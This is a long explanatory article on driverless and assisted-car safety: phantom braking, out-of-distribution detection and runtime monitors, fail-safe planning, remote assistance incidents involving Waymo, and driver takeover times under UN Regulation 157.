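On 16 February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly on clear roads, which drivers called "phantom braking". NHTSA had received 354 complaints in nine months and estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars, according to its opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Some drivers said this happened repeatedly on a single drive.

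Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on 2 July that NHTSA had closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the agency had about 25,900 incident reports from its own and Tesla's records, and none involved a crash. According to the closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

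The mildest of those reports corresponds to a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, and the most severe, a loss of 20 mph in one second, to 8.9. The second figure is harder than the firm braking assumed elsewhere in these examples, but a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared would still lose only about 16 metres of the gap. At 70 mph, a car half a second behind is about that close, so a tailgater would have had almost no margin. Most drivers leave more room, which fits NHTSA's conclusion that the cars did not lose enough distance to cause a collision.

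NHTSA did not attribute the braking to an OOD detector, but some of Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity had also affected the number of complaints, so the decline may overstate the improvement. The closing document has no figures on whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles, as would be expected if Tesla had simply raised a threshold.

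The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard" but said closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. The result also depended on a driver who could see that the road was clear and press the accelerator, whereas a driverless car would have to recognise the false alarm itself.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All the calculations so far count a flag as correct if the scene was unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong test. A monitor exists to stop wrong outputs, so they would judge it by how many of the network's errors it rejects and how many correct outputs it lets through. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

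D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining the network changes it.

Inputs that resemble a network's training data overlap only partly with the inputs it classifies correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs until a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 37.9 percent, but it still recognised a cat in the brightest version. An OOD detector that rejected that picture would correctly flag it as unfamiliar but would discard a correct answer. The network also misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog from the same collection as its training images, and a perfect OOD detector would have accepted that photograph.

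The second mismatch is the dangerous one on the road. Li, Sarro and colleagues found that the pedestrian detectors they tested missed about 24 percent of adults, even though adults on foot are among the most familiar sights on a street.

Guérin and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which was told correctly whether each image was familiar or unfamiliar. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and ran two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 tests. In the 18 tests with new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. It did worse on altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

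These tests used small images of animals, vehicles and house numbers, not driving scenes. The share of missed errors also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 percent of familiar inputs and on all unfamiliar ones. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector catches 95 percent of the errors. If 1 in 1,000 is unfamiliar, which is far more than in ordinary driving, it catches 2 percent. Many errors on familiar inputs are brief or harmless, so the detector may be able to prevent more than 2 percent of crashes.

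The same flag can also count as a false alarm in one test and a correct warning in another. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a traffic-sign network's internal activity matches no pattern stored from training. The monitor flagged 4.58 percent of familiar signs. If it is scored as an OOD detector, all of those flags are false alarms. But the network had misread 54.54 percent of the flagged signs, and a test of error detection would count those flags as correct.

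Guérin and colleagues also suggest leaving a network's mistakes out of the data used to train its monitor. Networks make mistakes even on their own training data, and a monitor fitted to all of that data learns to accept those mistakes as normal. Excluding them raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, with no visible loss in precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, also evaluates monitors by the errors they reject.

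### The case for keeping OOD detection

Part of the dispute is about definitions. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines an input as OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. By this definition, the brightened cat is not OOD, because the model generalised to it. Hodge and colleagues also include gaps in the model itself, such as a traffic sign that was in the training data but that the network failed to learn because its engineers had tuned the training for the best overall score. This broader definition covers most of what Guérin and colleagues want to catch, but it does not make a detector that measures distance from the training data any better at finding the misread frog.

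*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor checks operating conditions, an OOD monitor checks the input before the network processes it, and a model-scope monitor checks the network's features or output. Under this classification, most published "OOD detectors", including those based on softmax, energy or Mahalanobis distance, are model-scope monitors.

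The team tested one simple monitor of each type on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against a normal approach. The OOD monitor flagged images with extreme values for brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) or number of edges. The model-scope monitor flagged outputs whose logits fell outside the range seen in correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 simulated images.

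| Monitor | Images rejected (%) | Share of errors caught (%) | Correct outputs lost (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5 | 23 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 19.1 | 20 | 15.0 |
| Model scope | 10.6 | 20 | 6.6 |
| All three | 40.8 | 48 | 31.1 |

The OOD monitor was barely better than chance on these images. It rejected 19.1 percent of them, and rejecting that share at random would catch about 19 percent of the errors. The model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as chance would. All three monitors together caught 48 percent, compared with 41 percent for random rejection at the same rate. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate catches. They also judge that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

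The ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images with brightness, blur, fog and noise. The network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images under the heaviest noise. The OOD monitor caught every error, while the model-scope monitor caught about 6 percent. Dario and colleagues explain that a model-scope monitor relies on the network's own features, which the corruption also disturbs. This supports running an independent check on the input first.

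However, the OOD monitor caught every error under heavy noise by rejecting every image. It also rejected every image with moderate defocus blur, although the network was right on 58 percent of them. With moderate frosted-glass blur, both monitors caught only about 16 percent of the errors. Because this OOD monitor uses four properties of the whole image, it would probably not flag a crate in an otherwise normal scene.

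### Detectors looking through a dirty lens

Dirt and blur can also make it harder for a detector to recognise unfamiliar objects. Researchers in Linz, Austria, tested current OOD detectors on camera-based driving tasks with worn image sensors, contaminated lenses, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every detector. Changing a single pixel, as can happen when a sensor ages, sometimes altered performance noticeably.

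A threshold set with a new, clean camera may therefore become wrong as the car ages, even if the road stays the same. If wear raises the scores of familiar scenes, false alarms increase. If it lowers the scores of unfamiliar objects, the detector misses more hazards without any warning that this is happening.

Ordinary image datasets make such effects hard to study because earlier processing may have left unknown traces in the images. *Revealing Inherent and Counterintuitive Sensitivities of Out-Of-Distribution Detection Methods* (2024), a talk from Linz, introduced a program called Shapetastic that generates annotated images from scratch, so researchers know how each one was made.

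Another approach is to monitor the camera separately, because a high OOD score alone does not show whether the cause is a crate on the road or mud on the lens, and the car should respond differently to each. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) argues that most OOD methods measure general deviation from the training data without organising it by type of degradation. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) notes that standard image-quality scores reduce an image to one number, which leaves out the type of damage, where it is and how much it endangers perception.

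### What familiar data cannot teach

An OOD detector usually has to learn where to draw the line without seeing what lies on the other side. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when this is possible at all. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of situations if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, gets its expected error as close as one likes to the lowest achievable in every one of those situations. The error is

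R_α = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out

where R_in is the error on familiar inputs, R_out is the error on unfamiliar ones and α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn the best possible detector in every situation from familiar data alone. One obstacle is that the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a dark patch appears in 10 percent of familiar images, where it is tar, and in 50 percent of unfamiliar ones, where it is a plank. If α is the share of all images that are unfamiliar, accepting the patch as familiar gives an error of 0.5α, and rejecting it gives 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better if α is below one sixth, and rejecting is better above that. A developer can't estimate α or the 50 percent from training data that contains no planks, so collecting more of that data won't show which choice is better.

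Detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, because a finite set of familiar examples does not show where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues showed that standard fully connected networks can learn detection without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But there are 256 to the power of three million possible one-megapixel colour images, so meeting the condition is little reassurance in practice.

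Choosing a better threshold would not remove these limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the same team proved similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold.

The theorems are about guarantees that hold across a whole range of situations, so they don't rule out a detector that works well for particular roads and obstacles. Fang and colleagues also proved positive results, including for images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. They concluded that different situations need different algorithms.

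Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes detection easier. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept any input within τ of a stored familiar example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as it stores more examples. But it can need an enormous number of examples. If the familiar data varies freely in 20 features, halving τ multiplies the number needed to cover it by about a million.

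Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and the benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A surfboard on tarmac probably looks very different from familiar road scenes, but a grey plank on a grey road may look almost the same as them.

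## What a driverless car does after it detects something unfamiliar

Once a detector flags an unfamiliar object, such as a crate, a driverless car's response can range from leaving a little more room to stopping in the lane. Every response depends on the car still perceiving some part of the scene correctly, which is uncertain when the scene contains something outside its software's training data.

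### From more room to a full stop

| Response | What the car must still perceive correctly |
|---|---|
| Leave more room | The edges of the unfamiliar object, and whether the space beside it is free |
| Slow down | How far ahead the road is clear, and how close the traffic behind is |
| Take another route | Where the hazard or closure begins, and whether the other road is open |
| Ask a remote person | That it needs help, and any changes around it while it waits |
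| Pull over | A free and firm space, and any cyclists or vehicles on the way to it |
| Stop in the lane | The road just ahead, the traffic behind, and whether the car would block a junction or an emergency vehicle |

Slowing down early can greatly reduce the impact speed when detection comes late. Suppose a weak early warning makes the car slow from 120 to 100 km/h, and the detector confirms a crate ahead only at 59 metres. If the car then brakes at once at 6 metres per second squared, it hits the crate at 29 km/h, instead of the 72 km/h it would have hit it at if it had still been travelling at 120 km/h. If the warning is false, ten seconds at the lower speed delay the passengers by less than two seconds.

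Rerouting works only if the car recognises what it should avoid. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway near Burlingame that was closed for construction. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. In May, Waymo had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

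Stopping in the lane requires the least perception, because the car doesn't have to find a gap in traffic or judge the edge of the road. That makes it a natural last resort when the car can interpret little of the scene. Engineers call a stable stopped state with an acceptably low crash risk a minimal risk condition, but whether a stop qualifies depends on where the car stops. A stopped car may only annoy people on a quiet street, but on a motorway it is an obstacle.

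### Always having a way to stop

If a car starts looking for a safe way to stop only after an alarm, there may not be one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that always keeps a safe stopping path available. The car starts with one that the planner has already checked. At each step, the planner looks for a path that makes progress and also leaves a safe way to stop at the next step. If it finds one, the car follows it and stores the new stopping path. If it doesn't, the car follows the stopping path from the previous step.

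To check a path, the planner calculates every position that other road users could reach and makes sure the path doesn't overlap with any of them. It also has to fit the stop into the stretch of road that the sensors can cover:

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, τ the delay before it brakes, a its deceleration and d the distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle.

A car travelling at 120 km/h, with a half-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, covers 16.7 metres before braking and 92.6 while braking, or about 109 metres in total. If it detects a half-metre crate at 118 metres, it can stop with about 9 metres to spare. If heavy rain cut the detection range to 80 metres and the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the car would need 202 metres to stop from the same speed. It would have to slow to about 74 km/h to be able to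 stop within its detection range.

The choice of reserve path also affects comfort. Planning for hard braking lets the car drive faster, but passengers get a rougher stop if the car has to use that path. If the reserve path must end in a gentle stop, the car has to drive more slowly or switch to that path more often.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour must supply both a planned path and a fail-safe path, and a separate verifier checks the fail-safe path against the worst that other road users might do. In *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a car whose planner runs out of time can use the latest safe path from the unfinished calculation, a safe part of the previous plan, or a path that brings it to a halt.

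*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies this approach to road users the car can't see. It cites three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid another road user from a Waymo car. The paper's planner models a hopeful future, in which visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from behind the obstruction. It also tracks everywhere a hidden, rule-abiding vehicle could be. The car follows the hopeful plan only while it can still avoid a collision if such a vehicle appears. Because the planner also allows for what the car will see a moment later, it can avoid some needless braking. The paper demonstrates this in simulation.

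*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of planning proactive. A proactive planner, like the one Sinha and colleagues tested in simulated drone flights, keeps several responses possible while the situation is still unclear. A reactive planner switches to a fallback once it has identified the problem, such as a failed sensor. For the crate, a proactive planner could slow the car in a position from which it can either stop or change lanes.

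These planners' guarantees don't cover perception errors. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. An OOD detector helps if the planner treats the flagged area as occupied, but if the detector misses the crate, the approved stopping path can run through it. Zheng and colleagues found that methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, while those for OOD events rely heavily on testing.

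### Advice from a remote person

A car that has stopped safely may still be unable to continue on its own. Companies then use remote assistance, in which a person looks at the car's sensor data and gives information or advice. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, described its version in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. When a lorry meets something like an unusual road closure, it sends a request for help, and a specialist suggests what to do. The lorry's own software does all the steering and braking, and follows the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

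Motional and Waymo describe much the same arrangement in their letters to Markey. A Motional car stops or slows, then sends a remote agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo sends each request to any available agent with the right training, who returns to the pool after answering. Its agents don't watch particular cars.

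Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training as of February 2026.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, says that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help. Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026, after its cars became better at changing lanes and driving around obstacles. These percentages don't show whether the total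 number of interactions fell.

Waymo says the average answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to look and decide. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Among the companies that gave figures to Markey's office, average delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds.

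Markey's office warns that such delays could leave an agent with outdated information, and cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving dangerous. Delay matters less when the agent is advising a stationary car. The agent also takes much longer to think than the data takes to transmit. At 120 km/h, the car would still have to brake for the crate before asking for help, and Waymo says it doesn't design these requests for avoiding collisions.

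There are also no published figures on how often the advice is wrong. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo tests its agents on correctness and suspends their certification after a mistake, but withheld its incident records as confidential. The best-documented error appears in a federal investigation.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop, because the road was undivided. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

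NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. No crash occurred.

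The car stopped for the school bus and sent the right question to a human, who answered it incorrectly. The car then passed the bus illegally. A more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped, because the car had already detected the bus. The incident came a month after Waymo told regulators it was recalling its software over earlier school-bus violations.

The companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice, and Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The safeguard probably works better when the car can detect the error itself. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, for example, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. In Austin, the car requested help with something its software was uncertain about, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer.

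It could still have combined the answer with its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 percent, and agents get such questions wrong 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16 percent

That chance is too high to drive past children boarding a bus. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to 0.4 percent, but the car would have to wait a few more seconds. These figures are invented, and the NTSB account doesn't include the car's confidence level. Two agents given the same poor image might also make the same mistake.

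The agent was in Michigan, so the longer delay to Waymo's overseas centres can't explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had no connection with Waymo, so the car did better than the drivers around it until it received the answer.

### When hundreds of cars wait at once

Stopping to ask for help causes different problems when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car also waits for an agent to confirm that it can go.

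Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

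Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo said not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights and some were due to ordinary congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them.

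A rough calculation shows how a blackout could overload such a system. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. It hasn't published request rates or handling times, so the ones used here are guesses. If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents can answer 140 a minute. If each car requests help once an hour, only 50 requests arrive a minute. But if 800 of the cars are in a blackout, and each needs help again after two minutes of driving, the agents can't keep up. The other 2,200 cars still need 37 answers a minute, which leaves 103 for the cars in the blackout. Each of those cars gets an answer only every 7.8 minutes, so it drives for two minutes and waits for nearly six.

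*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40 percent more calls than usual, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One staff member spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

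A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the blackout began. Stationary cars also delayed public transport in at least seven incidents, once by 41 minutes.

Waymo and the city disagree about how serious this was. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The company also said the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's proceeding should address. The city accepts that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Still, a 40-minute ambulance delay can do serious harm without a collision, so crash statistics would leave out much of the harm from stopping.

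At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that staff or first responders had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it has per remote operator, or when it would increase its capacity. According to The Voice of San Francisco, one of the city's supervisors contrasted the hotline's wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

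Waymo has since added internal alerts for surges in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can also mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to send requests at dark signals, according to Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the calculation above, the agents could just keep up if the cars sent requests a quarter as often. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency.

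When a car sends fewer questions to people, they also check fewer of its decisions. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop has to recognise the officer without human help. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises. Waymo's cars disrupted traffic there again during the fireworks on 4 July 2026.

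## Handing control back to a driver in time

A driverless car can stop and wait for a remote agent's answer, but a car with a driver on board usually hands over control while it is still moving, so it keeps travelling during every second the driver needs to take over. A Level 3 car can request a takeover only if it has detected the problem, and a Level 2 car may give no warning.

### From the alert to a stable car

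Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is reading on a phone when the car detects the crate and issues a takeover request. The driver then goes through several steps, some of which overlap.

| Step | What the driver does | Part of takeover time? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Hears a chime or feels the seat vibrate | Yes |
| Look up | Moves their eyes from the phone to the road | Yes |
| Understand the scene | Finds the crate, judges its distance and checks the next lane | Partly |
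| Choose | Decides whether to brake or change lanes | Partly |
| Act | Presses the brake or turns the wheel | Only until the first input |
| Stabilise the car | Straightens up and matches the speed of the traffic | No |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) measures takeover time from the request, or from the hazard's appearance if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, many researchers count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. The review also cites studies in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different scenarios,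 perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel before they know what is wrong.

A driver who takes over quickly can still do it badly. One who swerves after one second without checking the next lane may hit another car. Researchers assess takeover quality with measures such as the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the shortest time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit the obstacle if it kept its current speed. These measures can conflict, because hard braking keeps the car further from the obstacle but gives the driver behind less time to react. Liang and colleagues found 38 such measures in the literature and no accepted standard.

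### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, the usual baseline, combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

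| Comparison | Average change in takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert only | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Longer takeover times with a longer time budget (the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit) do not indicate worse driving, because drivers tend to use the extra time. In one experiment at 120 km/h, they took 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget.

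The second-takeover effect suggests that laboratory averages may be too optimistic. Participants know that a takeover is likely and often practise several in an hour, whereas a driver on the road might go months without one and pay less attention as a result. Almost all the studies also used simulators, and only five used a real car.

However, drivers responded faster in the available road data. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Test drivers are usually trained to expect failures, which may explain much of the difference.

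Average times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In their slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual times could be much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

### Three seconds at 70 mph

A car at 70 mph travels 31.3 metres a second, so it covers about 94 metres during a 3-second takeover, before any braking. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared adds 82 metres, for a total of about 175 metres.

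The next table includes two slow drivers, whose takeover times come from an invented but plausible distribution. The distribution is log-normal, with a mean of 3 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a long tail of slow responses.

| Driver | Takeover time (seconds) | Metres travelled before acting | Metres travelled before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in manufacturers' data | 1.1 | 36 | 117 |
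| Average in the meta-analysis | 2.7 | 85 | 167 |
| Worked example | 3.0 | 94 | 175 |
| Slower than 95 percent of drivers | 5.8 | 181 | 263 |
| Slower than 99 percent of drivers | 8.1 | 253 | 335 |

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds, which is 219 metres at this speed. Only about 2 percent of the drivers in the invented distribution take longer than that to respond. But a driver who has to stop within the 219 metres must start braking within 4.4 seconds, and about 15 percent are slower than that. A 10-second budget would reduce the share who can't stop in time to under 2 percent.

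Liang and colleagues therefore split the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer for dealing with the hazard. The studies they compare recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that also reported takeover times, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds. If the request comes very early, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm.

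The car can give the driver more time only if it detects the problem early enough. At 70 mph, a car that detects the crate from 118 metres away will reach it in 3.8 seconds. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond starts braking 24 metres from the crate and hits it at 59 mph. If the car brakes by itself after half a second, it stops about 21 metres short of the crate.

### What helps drivers take over well

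For *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), Liang, Kästle and colleagues had 57 drivers each take over from an automated car nine times in a simulator, on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Seven seconds before the car would reach a crash scene, three beeps and a text message told the driver to take over, and the driver had to change lanes to get past. They varied the traffic from 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre and gave the drivers memory tasks at three levels of difficulty.

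The researchers analysed 466 of the takeovers by training models to predict each driver's performance. Every model used information about the driver, such as age and experience. They then added measures of situational awareness (how well the driver was following what was happening) and spare capacity (the driver's ability minus the demands of the task).

Accounting for drivers' situational awareness reduced the prediction error by 9 percent for how quickly they pressed the button to take control and by 10 percent for how quickly they looked at the road. Accounting for their spare capacity made no significant difference to either. For takeover time, which involves a deliberate response, spare capacity reduced the error by 12 percent and situational awareness by 6 percent. For how risky the takeover felt, spare capacity reduced it by 26 percent and situational awareness by 13 percent. Spare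 capacity was also the more important factor for takeover quality overall.

A driver who has been watching the road can thus respond quickly and still handle the situation badly if it is too demanding. But the drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover, so the experiment can't show whether low capacity caused bad takeovers or bad takeovers lowered the ratings.

The same problem affects proposals for cars to predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the time budget to match. The best model in the experiment was wrong by 0.88 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 24 metres, even though the model used ratings a car could not have before the takeover.

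The type of hazard also matters. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested 38 drivers with two hazards: a pedestrian who walked into the road and a crashed or stopped vehicle blocking the left lane. They timed each driver from the first control input until the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. This measure excludes reaction time and covers the part of the takeover that most studies leave out.

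Without a secondary task, drivers needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the vehicle. They braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 metres per second squared compared with 2.1 for the vehicle. The longer time isn't necessarily worse, since waiting for someone to finish crossing may be the safest response. But a driver who reacts within 3 seconds can still be dealing with the hazard long after that.

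Having a conversation or doing a spoken memory task beforehand did not significantly change these times. Both of Azimi and colleagues' tasks left the driver's eyes and hands free, so this result is consistent with the meta-analysis, where the large delay came from holding a device.

### The ten-second rule for Level 3 cars

Many countries apply the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules for Level 3 motorway systems. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h and calls the takeover request a "transition demand".

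For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry, as the crate did.

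The car keeps driving after the demand and may slow down. It must strengthen the alert within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a stop with a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can begin no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. If the car or the driving system has a severe fault, the manoeuvre may begin at once. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and switch on its hazard lights.

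At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down during those 10 seconds travels 361 metres, then needs another 163 metres to stop, for a total of 524 metres and 19 seconds. This is workable for an exit the car can anticipate from its map, but not for a crate it detects 118 metres ahead.

The regulation has a separate rule for such cases. If the car can avoid a collision only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or more, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself. At 120 km/h with a half-second delay, avoiding the crate requires braking at 5.5 metres per second squared, so the car has to brake whatever the driver does. The 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, and it may reach the hazard sooner.

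These times come from the version in force since January 2023. According to the summaries in *UN R157* (2022), on the online vehicle-rules register GlobalAutoRegs, the next four supplements cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, not the timing of handovers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted separate rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A UNECE working party had also proposed a fifth supplement to Regulation 157 for a vote that month. It would exempt systems already approved under the new rules.

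### Why Level 2 drivers get no such promise

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to recognise every situation in which it must hand control back to the driver. No equivalent requirement applies to Level 2 cars. In the document behind UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, UNECE (2024) states that drivers always remain responsible and must permanently monitor the surroundings and the system's performance.

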